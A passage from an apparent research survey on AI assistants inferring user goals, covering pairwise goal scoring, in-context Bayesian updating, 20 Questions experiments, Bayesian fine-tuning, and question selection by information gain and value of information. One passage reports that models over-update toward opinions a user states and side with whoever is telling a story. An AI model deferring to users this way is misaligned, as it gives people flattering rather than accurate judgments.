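| List | Win points | Loss points | Share of points won | Beta mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The main text describes the mean as the share of points won, which would be 1 for A. The pseudocode adds one to both counts first, so A gets 0.83 and just misses the threshold despite winning every comparison. A third win would raise it to 0.875. A list with one loss needs eight wins to reach 0.85.

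### Why the win rates are not probabilities

The three means in the example add up to 1.63. They rank the lists but don't show how probable each one is. A perfect judge would produce exactly these results whether the true probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1% or 34%, 33% and 33%. The assistant should go ahead in the first case, but in the second it should ask or find an action that suits all three lists. The planner in CLIPS can distinguish these cases, but GOOD's planner receives the same numbers in both.

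A list's score also depends on which other lists it is compared with. If the language model adds an absurd fourth list, such as one for cat food, A will beat it and cross the threshold, although the shopper has said nothing new. Adding a paraphrase of A has a similar effect. The two versions tie as equally likely, the extra point raises A's mean to 0.86, and the assistant treats A as certain. In a posterior, by contrast, adding a candidate can never make an existing one more probable.

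The variance has a related problem, since it measures how many comparisons the language model has made, not how much the shopper has revealed. After one vague sentence from the shopper, an assistant with 20 lists would make 57 comparisons, and the variances would already be small. Giving two points for each win shrinks them further, because it has the same effect as counting each comparison twice.

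The comparison prompt also asks which list better represents what the person wants, but adds that the more likely list shouldn't contain anything dangerous to her. This is a sensible safeguard for a shopping assistant, but it means the score no longer measures only what she wants, and a person who does want something risky may appear not to.

One advantage of win rates over a posterior that treats the candidates as mutually exclusive is that compatible goals can all score highly. "Vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy" can both be true, and GOOD can treat both as certain if they tie with each other and beat every other candidate. Ma and colleagues present the algorithm as a practical approximation and don't claim that it is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the right answer, so the main evidence for it has to come from how well the assistant performs.

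### How well GOOD performed

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that tracked no goals and based its actions on the full conversation. They also tested a simpler form of GOOD that keeps the lists but just asks a language model to pick the most likely one. In the shopping task, ten simulated shoppers wanted ingredients for a cake or a dinner. In the robot task, four simulated people wanted breakfast or a rearranged desk. A language-model judge scored the results:

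| Task and model | Full conversation, no goals | GOOD, one prompt | GOOD, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5% (4 min) | 84.1% (8 min) | 80.4% (6 min) |
| Shopping, o4-mini | 78.3% (4 min) | 78.3% (43 min) | 82.7% (10 min) |
| Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | 31.5% (4 min) | 54.0% (17 min) | 66.4% (14 min) |
| Robot, o4-mini | 44.6% (4 min) | 66.8% (54 min) | 69.2% (19 min) |

Tracking goals helped most in the robot task. Without it, the assistant often talked at length, then repeated useless actions or got stuck. Ma and colleagues think the long conversation confused its planner. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the planner a short, clear statement of what to do, whether or not the scores behind it are accurate.

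The pairwise comparisons added less. They beat the single prompt in three of the four rows, but one of those differences was small compared with the variation between runs. Human raters hardly distinguished the two forms of GOOD. For shopping, they gave the pairwise form 74.8% and the single prompt 76.8%, and for the robot, 63.5% and 61.9%. Both forms clearly beat the assistant without goals. This reverses the pattern from 2024, when the scoring method made a significant difference but tracking goals did not. The models, prompts and rating scales all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell which result would generalize.

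The judge's scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot task, but each correlation rests on only three pairs of averages, one for each method. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.85 about 18% of the time. In the robot task, the judge gave the pairwise form 76% and the single prompt 48%, a difference of 28 points, while the human ratings of the two differed by less than two points.

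The newest tests use more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and add programming. Ten simulated users each want a Python function, such as one that finds every multiple of a given number in a range. Some also ask for very descriptive variable names or a comment on every line. A further test uses five real software problems from GitHub. The newest tests also add a second baseline, which acts on a summary of the conversation. Ma and colleagues report that GOOD improved alignment with users' wishes across the domains.

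For shopping, these tests score carts with a detailed formula that is surprisingly lenient about allergies. Required ingredients make up 40% of the score, useful additions 20%, extras 10% and the absence of forbidden items 30%. A cart with one forbidden item still earns 3 of the 10 points in that last category. For Emily, the simulated shopper with a dairy allergy, a cart with every required ingredient, one useful addition, one extra and a pack of butter would score 8 out of 10. A dairy-free cart that lacked half of the required ingredients would get the same score. The human raters used a simpler scale and were told to be strict about allergies, so the correlation of 0.99 doesn't validate this formula.

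GOOD's extra steps take more time and money. The single-prompt form was usually the most expensive and the summary baseline the cheapest, and both forms of GOOD usually needed more rounds than the baselines. For GOOD, these comparisons use the best-performing of three or four model combinations in each domain, while the baselines had only one. The team also chose the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.02 after experiments with one of the ten shoppers used in the tests.

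A separate score for interpretability favours GOOD by design. A language-model judge rates how clearly the assistant's actions follow from its stated goals, and how well the conversation justifies each change to those goals. The baselines state no goals, and Ma and colleagues instruct the judge to count this as a failure. A fairer test would measure whether people who can see the lists of goals notice the assistant's mistakes sooner and correct them more easily. Ma and colleagues proposed studying such corrections in future work.

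## Whether a language model can update its own beliefs about a user

Most of the methods so far use a language model inside a larger program that stores the candidate goals, multiplies the probabilities and selects which goals to keep. A much simpler assistant would give the model the whole conversation and ask it what the user wants. When the user says something new, the assistant adds it to the prompt and asks again. This in-context updating takes one call to the model instead of dozens, and if it worked well enough, the larger program would be unnecessary.

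There is a theoretical reason to expect it to work. Text comes from many writers with many purposes, so a model that predicts the next word well must in effect infer what kind of text it is continuing. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review that treats machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes the ideal prediction in a form that amounts to

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | z) P(z | text so far)

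where the sum runs over the hidden "concepts" z that could lie behind the text. The last term is a posterior. If z is a shopper's goal, a perfect predictor of her next sentence already has a belief about what she wants.

Real models fall short of this ideal, and the evidence on how far is mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested models on biased coins and found that they often start from a poor prior but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also used coins to test seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often updated too little after seeing the flips, while the larger ones often became overconfident. These coin tests involve only one unknown number, though, whereas a person's goal can be any of a vast number of sentences.

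### One model, two beliefs

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a more basic problem, which is that a language model may have no single belief to update. In probability theory it makes no difference whether one starts with the goal or with the answer:

P(g) P(y | g) = P(y) P(g | y)

Here g is a goal and y is the person's answer to a question. A language model can supply all four terms, but it produces each from a different prompt, and its training doesn't force the two sides to be equal.

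Suppose an assistant is about to ask a shopper whether she would like oat milk, and considers only "no dairy" and "cheapest". It could prompt the model for her goal and then for the answer someone with that goal would give. It could also prompt for her answer and then for the goal of someone who answered that way. The results might look like this:

| | Goal first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes | 34% | 50% |
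| "No dairy", if she says yes | 53% | 80% |
| "No dairy", if she says no | 3% | 10% |
| "No dairy", before she answers | 20% | 45% |

Each column is internally consistent. In the left column, the model gives "no dairy" a probability of 20%, and a yes has a probability of 0.9 under "no dairy" and 0.2 under "cheapest". The 45% in the right column is the average of 80% and 10%, weighted by how likely each answer is. But the same model produced both columns, so it has two different beliefs, 20% and 45%, about a shopper who hasn't said anything yet.

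The answer-first belief about the shopper can also change with the question the assistant is thinking of asking her. If that question were about price instead, the same procedure might give "no dairy" 30%.

Bayesian beliefs must satisfy the martingale property, which means that a current belief equals the average of the beliefs that the next piece of evidence could lead to. They must also stay the same if independent pieces of evidence arrive in a different order. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass tests of these properties, and their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt.

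A designer therefore has to choose which of the model's probabilities to trust. Choudhury and colleagues start with the goal because their method needs a full probability distribution over whichever item comes second. That distribution is easier to get for a yes-or-no answer, where the model only divides its probability between two words, than for a goal written as free text, where the probabilities are spread over a vast number of sentences and depend heavily on wording.

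### Twenty questions with GPT-4o

To test these choices, Choudhury and colleagues had language models play 20 Questions. One model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and a separate model, which is given the hidden target, answers them. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The questioner never receives this list, so it can guess only targets it generates itself.

BED-LLM rebuilds its belief after every answer. It prompts the model for a varied batch of candidates that fit the conversation, then checks each one against every earlier question, deleting it if the model gives the actual answer too low a probability for that candidate. It also keeps candidates from the previous turn that fit the newest answer. It then removes duplicates, weights the remaining candidates equally, and picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

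The filter is necessary because models propose candidates that contradict what they have just read. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, but its 15 guesses included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Choudhury and colleagues found that such contradictions become more common as the conversation gets longer. The filter works because the model is better at checking one name against one question than at writing a list of names that satisfy every condition.

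The table gives GPT-4o's success rates, which have standard errors of up to five percentage points.

| Version | Difference from BED-LLM | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | None | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| In-context beliefs | Uses the model's raw guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Reverse factorisation | Starts with the answer when scoring questions | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Direct prompting | Model writes the next question itself | 45% | 45% | 34% |
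| Direct prompting with reasoning | Model reasons in writing, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |

In the row for in-context beliefs, only the way the assistant builds its belief changes. The filter may not explain the whole difference, however, because BED-LLM also uses a prompt that asks for varied hypotheses and gives equal weight to all hypotheses that pass the filter. Equal weighting counteracts the model's tendency to put most of its probability on a few hypotheses.

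The reverse factorisation isolates the coherence problem by keeping the filtered beliefs but scoring each question by predicting the answer first and then the target. Both this version and the one with in-context beliefs did worse than BED-LLM with all six models in all three categories.

Direct prompting, in which the model simply reads the conversation and chooses its own questions, reached 45%. The 25% is the success rate when questions are scored against the model's in-context beliefs, which did worse than direct prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and category. This is probably because scoring picks questions that divide the candidate list neatly, which is useless if the list is wrong, whereas a model without scoring tends to ask sensible general questions. Direct prompting with reasoning is a fairer comparison for BED-LLM, which beat it by 31 percentage points on animals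 and 15 on things.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones probably contradict themselves less. The game also suits a filter unusually well, since a hidden animal either has feathers or doesn't. People's answers are less reliable. If a shopper who avoids dairy buys cheese for a friend, a strict filter permanently removes the hypothesis "no dairy", while Bayes' rule would only lower its probability.

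A lenient filter has the opposite problem, because it gives equal weight to every goal it keeps. Suppose each of five answers has a probability of 0.9 under one goal and 0.3 under another, and the filter deletes a goal only when an answer's probability under it is below 0.2. The filter keeps both goals with equal weight, although Bayes' rule would favour the first by 243 to 1.

### Learning from an ideal guesser

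One could also train a model to update its beliefs properly instead of correcting them from outside. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user may strongly or weakly prefer high values, strongly or weakly prefer low values, or have no preference. That gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all.

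With so few possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with equal probabilities, deletes every combination that conflicts with the user's choice, and recommends flights based on the average of those that remain. On new sets of flights, this ideal assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight language models tested, went from 45% to 58%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. Human participants who played the assistant for 48 of the users went from 39% to 47%. Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Giving it 30 rounds instead of five made little difference, as did prompting it to reason step by step.

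Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user really wanted. In the other, it made the ideal assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The wrong guesses turned out to be the better lesson:

| Gemma 2, accuracy after five rounds | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
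|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on the true choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

In the first round, nothing in the conversation shows what the user wants, so a model trained on the user's true choices has to imitate answers it cannot work out. The ideal assistant's guesses, by contrast, always follow from the evidence so far. Mistakes in the training data don't help by themselves, since training on true choices with 40% random errors brought Gemma only to 45%.

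The extra training used only flights, so the other two columns measure transfer. The shopping task is more interesting because it uses real product descriptions and users who want things such as "machine washable" or "gluten free" products. Nobody wrote a Bayesian model for it. Training directly on shopping conversations did better still, at 84%.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose flights. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve with more rounds. Most people prefer cheap flights, so a model can often guess right without learning anything about the individual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this as a simple heuristic, "like assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". The heuristic fails for anyone with unusual tastes. Among the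 simulated users, untrained Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its prior.

With these human users, the models trained on the ideal assistant's guesses did better than the ideal assistant. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The ideal assistant's calculations were exact, but it wrongly assumed that choices always match preferences, so it ruled out a combination of preferences after a single conflicting choice. The trained language models had learned a rougher version of the same rule, which tolerated inconsistency better.

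### Having a belief and using it

A model can recommend the wrong flight because it failed to infer the user's preferences or because it inferred them and failed to apply them. Qiu and colleagues separated these causes by asking the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then having a program choose a flight from the ratings. This raised untrained Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. When the team gave Gemma the ideal assistant's belief in words, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Much of Gemma's problem was therefore in choosing a flight to match the preferences.

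Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap when models read up to 50 film ratings from an unknown user, with the titles removed, and had to decide which of four types of viewer the user was. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the viewer would rate another film.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the Gemma models that Qiu's team had trained. The version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Its errors were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave more probability on average to the ideal assistant's second choice (52%, compared with 48% for the other version) and less to its last (17%, compared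 with 26%). Changing the order of the first four rounds did not significantly affect either version.

To test whether the models represent beliefs, the team used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Probes on about layers 15 to 25 of the network's 42 could recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each preference. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses and could hardly recover the probabilities from untrained Gemma.

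A network can contain information that it never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the model's beliefs to see whether its recommendations changed. They averaged the internal states from 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as low prices, and blended that average into the model's internal states in other conversations. If the model's choice depends on its belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on true choices scored 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

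The beliefs therefore influence the choice only in part. Changing a single position in a single layer had no effect, so the team had to alter 33 positions in the text across eight layers. In the upper layers, the probes could still detect the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

The team also fed the decoded beliefs into the explicit formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses, agreement with the ideal recommendation rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find. For the model trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had picked up information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

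It is less clear whether the trained model carries a belief from one round to the next, as a Bayesian program does. In an exploratory test, Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation the model could combine. Agreement fell to 68% when the model could only gather all the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only pass a running belief from round to round. The model seems to behave more as if it rereads the whole conversation each time than as if it updates a stored belief, though neither description fits well.

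### From 624 preferences to any sentence

The flight experiments show that a language model can learn to update beliefs over a small, fixed set of preferences. Every user cares only about the four features listed in every flight description, and gives each feature one of five weights. No user wants, for example, to avoid a particular airline or arrive in time for a funeral. The true goal is always among the 624 candidate goals, so the experiments don't test what a trained model does when the goal is missing.

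The shopping task comes closer, since the user's wishes can involve almost any product attribute. But the assistant only has to pick from the products on offer, and it can do so by favouring those that resemble the user's earlier choices. It never has to propose "no dairy" as an explanation for those choices or decide whether to ask about it.

Probing has a similar limit, since a researcher must think of dairy before looking for a belief about it. Tsvilodub and colleagues could look for a belief about price because they knew price was one of the four features.

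The teaching method also needs an ideal assistant for the model to imitate, and someone has to write that assistant's list of preferences a user might have. This would matter less if the skill carried over to very different tasks, but the evidence on that is mixed. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a Bayesian program on three puzzles that require asking questions. In one, the model learns a user's tastes from ten comparisons between films and then recommends a new film. In the other two, it works out hidden logic circuits or guesses a secret word.

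The model improved greatly on the puzzles it had trained on. It solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, up from none, and found the secret word in an average of 3.4 guesses instead of 32. But when Li and colleagues trained it on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, they found little transfer. Hotels and web shopping share the format of the flight task, in which the assistant recommends an option and learns what the user preferred. Films, circuits and secret words have much less in common, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

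Li and colleagues also compared models trained only on the program's actions with models trained to write out its belief before acting. For the circuits, training on actions alone was almost enough, because the answers to the questions make up most of the solution. For the films, models trained only on actions gathered plenty of information but couldn't turn it into a good recommendation. Models that first wrote down the estimated weights and each film's score did much better.

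For open-ended goals, nobody can calculate the right posterior to compare a model's with. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model's own probabilities are consistent. They ask for its prior, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior, then check whether the posterior follows from the others by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives the goal "no dairy" a prior of 30%, and gives buying oat milk a probability of 80% if the user has that goal and 20% if not. After the user buys oat milk, its posterior should be 63%. A posterior of 85% would be an overreaction, given the model's other estimates.

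BASIL applies this to predictions about conversations and to moral and cultural judgments, and measures how much more a model updates when an opinion comes from the user rather than a third party. In models that already overreacted to evidence, this deference significantly increased the errors in most cases. Training on answers that fit Bayes' rule reduced both the deference and the errors. Samanta and colleagues found a related bias in disputes described on Reddit. Models that talked with the person telling the story sided with her more than models that only read the same facts.

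A passing remark could sway an assistant in the same way when it talks with a shopper about what she wants, and a consistency test might catch this. But the test can't detect a missing goal, because a model that gives "no dairy" a prior of zero and keeps it at zero whatever she buys is still consistent.

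## Choosing questions from a belief over goals

An assistant that can't tell whether a shopper wants "no dairy" or "cheapest" could wait for her to make more choices, but asking is usually quicker. It then has to decide which question to ask, and when to stop asking and act. Early systems relied on the language model to choose a good question. Later ones calculate each question's value from the assistant's belief about her goal.

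### Asking by prompt alone

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The prompt contained the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question. GPT-4 did not keep a list of candidate goals or calculate probabilities.

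The team tried three kinds of question generated by GPT-4: open-ended questions, such as what hobbies someone enjoys and why; yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like articles about health; and made-up cases for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine.

The study had 388 participants and covered which online articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 read the transcript and predicted the person's judgments on new cases. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and others labelled existing news articles.

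By the paper's count, GATE beat the written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on absolute improvement and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards early improvement. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions for all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for moral judgments. Participants also found yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking people about specific cases is useful because they don't always know their own rules until they see a case.

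Asking people questions could also change what they want. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift.

GATE doesn't check whether GPT-4's question is the most informative one, and the interview ends when time runs out. Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty. OPEN added one for ten weighted features, and the same measure works for goals written as sentences.

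### Expected information gain

The measure comes from a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It uses entropy, which describes how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.72 bits, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question q is the average drop in entropy over the goals g once the assistant hears the answer y:

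EIG(q) = H[P(g)] − Σ P(y | q) H[P(g | y, q)]

The same quantity can be calculated from the answers instead:

EIG(q) = H[P(y | q)] − Σ P(g) H[P(y | g, q)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the sum measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the assistant knew the goal. Choudhury and colleagues use this second form in BED-LLM because it needs only the probabilities of a few short answers. For each candidate, the language model gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A program averages these probabilities over the candidates, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the average of each candidate's entropy.

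They illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions in which the assistant already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. Its candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The figures are in bits:

| Possible question | Unpredictability now | Unpredictability if the target were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
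| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about Antarctica is useless because the answer is "no" for every candidate. The question "European?" splits the candidates fairly evenly, so the assistant can't predict the answer, and the model can answer it for nearly all of them. The assistant can't predict the answer about metal either, but that would be true even if it knew the target was Elvis, so it would learn almost nothing about the target's identity from the answer.

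### Unpredictable answers that reveal nothing

Earlier methods did not make this distinction because they assumed that each candidate determines the answer. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of ten products of the same type, such as HDMI cables, one of which a simulated customer wanted. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and scored each possible answer 0 or 1 for whether it was consistent with each product's description. A program then chose the question that should leave the least uncertainty.

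Over 150 such tasks, this method did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. That is close to the best possible result, since ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.3 bits and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Assuming fixed answers does little harm here because a product description settles many questions, such as whether a cable is two metres long.

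A person's goal determines the answers to far fewer questions. Suppose a shopper's goal is equally likely to be "no dairy" or "cheapest", and the assistant can ask "Would you like oat milk?" She would say yes with probability 0.9 under "no dairy" and 0.2 under "cheapest". The answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits now and would have 0.60 on average if the assistant knew her goal, so asking gains about 0.4 bits of information about the goal. The answer to "Do you usually shop in the morning?" has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not the assistant knows her goal, so asking gains nothing. An assistant that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would ask about mornings.

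If the assistant requires a fixed answer for every candidate, the model has to guess when it doesn't know, for example about whether Barack Obama prefers thrash metal. These arbitrary guesses might split the candidates in half, which would make the question look very useful.

Choudhury and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions in 20 Questions. All of them used the same filtered beliefs about the target. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

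| How the assistant chose its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Most even split, assuming fixed answers | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| GPT-4o's own choice from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |

The first two rows differ only in the term for unpredictability when the target is known. Including that term takes no extra calls to the model, because a program can calculate it from probabilities it already has. GPT-4o did much worse when prompted to judge which of the proposed questions was most informative. Calculating the gain takes time, though. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, all 100 animal games took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM, compared with 26 minutes when the model wrote its questions directly.

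The calculation doesn't seem to need many candidates. In one game, five possible questions had the same ranking with ten candidates as with 85.

### Asking about films

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on taste in films, which is vaguer than the properties of a secret animal. They took 200 real users' ratings from a film database and had OpenAI's o3 turn each set into a paragraph describing the user's taste. A language model then played a user with that profile. The assistant never saw the profiles and could ask five multiple-choice questions to work out what the user liked. The last option was always "none of the above".

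BED-LLM also represented each candidate goal as a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Before asking each question, it aimed for at least five of these paragraphs and compared eight possible questions. After each answer, it recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5.

BED-LLM's recommendations were ahead by the third question with every model tested, but the lead was smaller than in 20 Questions. The paper shows the average ratings only in graphs. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better overall than letting the model write its own questions. The paper gives the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream, which is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

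The film results are weaker evidence than the game results because the film task has no right answer to check against. The same model answered the questions and rated the films, using a one-paragraph profile written by another language model, whereas a real viewer might dislike a film that fits their profile.

Even a well-chosen question can fail if the person doesn't pay attention to the feature it is about. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot explain its question. If someone neglected the cup's distance from people while demonstrating a task, the robot asks her to focus on that distance when comparing two movements. It then treats her choice as evidence about that feature alone. In a user study, these explanations and the corrected starting belief each significantly improved the robot's estimate of what the person wanted, and each made the other more effective.

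### When information is worth nothing

Information gain ranks questions but doesn't determine when to stop asking them. Almost any relevant question reduces uncertainty a little, so designers either limit the number of questions or set a level of certainty at which the assistant acts. A good level is hard to know in advance. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned one for Llama 3.1 70B, the best stopping point was 25% below the assistant's maximum uncertainty in one setting and 85% below it in another.

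Information gain also doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. Suppose a shopper is either vegan or allergic to dairy, with equal probability, and the assistant only has to choose a milk for her coffee. It should buy oat milk either way, so asking which is true would yield one bit of information without improving the choice.

The value of information measures the benefit directly. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. If G(a, g) is how good action a is for someone with goal g, then

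value of acting now = maxₐ Σ P(g) G(a, g)

value of asking q = Σ P(y | q) maxₐ Σ P(g | y, q) G(a, g) − cost of q

The assistant should ask only if asking has the higher value. The two lines differ in where the action is chosen. An assistant that acts now must choose one action for all the goals, while one that asks can choose a different action for each answer.

Take a shopper who may or may not eat dairy. A butter cake is worth 10 to her if she does and nothing if she doesn't. A dairy-free cake is worth 7 if she eats dairy and 10 if she doesn't. The assistant can ask a question that she will answer correctly:

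| What the assistant is unsure about | Information gain | Best value without asking | Value after her answer | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan or allergic to dairy, 50% each | 1 bit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% chance that she avoids dairy | 0.72 bits | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 5% chance that she avoids dairy | 0.29 bits | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5% chance of a serious allergy, butter cake worth −50 | 0.29 bits | 7.15 | 10 | 2.85 |

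If asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the assistant should ask in the second and fourth cases. Ranking questions by information gain would instead put the worthless question about being vegan first. It would also give the two 5% cases the same score, although a mistake is a small disappointment in one and dangerous in the other. A question's value also depends on the task. Asking whether the shopper is vegan would be very useful if the assistant had to decide whether to use eggs.

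A free answer can't lower the expected reward, since the assistant could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. This argument assumes that the assistant's beliefs are sound and that it has the same actions to choose from before and after the answer. A language model that writes a new reply after each answer might write a worse one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking still pays, before costs, if the expected gain from choosing the best possible action exceeds

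ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

where D is the range of possible rewards, K is the number of replies the model writes, and δ is the highest chance that a given reply falls more than ε short of the best one. If D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the gain must exceed about a third when the model writes one reply, but only 0.05 when it writes five and picks the best. Asking can still pay when the gain is smaller than this, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

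### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the system Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies this idea to goals written as sentences. When someone asks an ambiguous question, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the person might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the ratings into weights that add up to one.
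2. The model writes a reply and rates how well it would serve each meaning. The weighted average is the value of replying now.
3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the five meanings and writes the answer that user would give.
4. After each simulated answer, REVOIR updates its weights, and the model writes and rates a new reply. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of the question.
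5. REVOIR subtracts a cost for long messages and asks the best question only if its value is higher than the value of replying now.

In the main tests, the assistant could write up to 100 words per message without penalty, and the user up to 50. Beyond these limits, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, equal to the highest possible reward, at twice the limit. A short question with a short answer carries no penalty, so REVOIR asks it whenever the expected improvement is above zero, up to ten questions per conversation.

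The weights are rougher than the formulas suggest. For these tests, the paper says only that REVOIR normalises the ratings. If it simply divides each rating by the total, ratings of 9 and 6 become 60% and 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Treated as log-likelihoods, the same ratings would give odds of about 20 to 1. Simple division would therefore leave the belief fairly flat even after a clear answer.

### Acting first and taking corrections

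A wrong reply does less harm if the person can correct it, because the correction also shows what she wants. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting now.

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of the person's goal. A suitable action earns 1 and an unsuitable one earns nothing. Either a question or a correction would raise its chance of getting the next action right to 90%, and either would cost the person 0.1 in effort. If she can't correct the assistant, acting now is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should ask. If she can correct it once, the values are

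acting now: 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92

asking first: 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.88

The assistant should now act instead of asking, because the user would have to answer the question every time but only has to correct the assistant when it guesses wrong.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning. Relying on that estimate would be dangerous if the person might not notice the mistake. The calculation also assumes that a wrong action does no lasting harm. A shopper who gets the wrong recipe can ask for another, but that won't help if her allergic guest has already eaten the cake. The framework's penalties can include such harm, though the ambiguous-question tests penalize only words.

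### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several right answers because there are several versions of the film. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one version in mind and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. ReAct is a common method in which the model reasons in writing and then decides whether to ask a question. For the two methods with adjustable word limits, the table uses the limits that gave the best score.

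| Method | Score without corrections | Questions | Score with corrections | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Ask until certain enough | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
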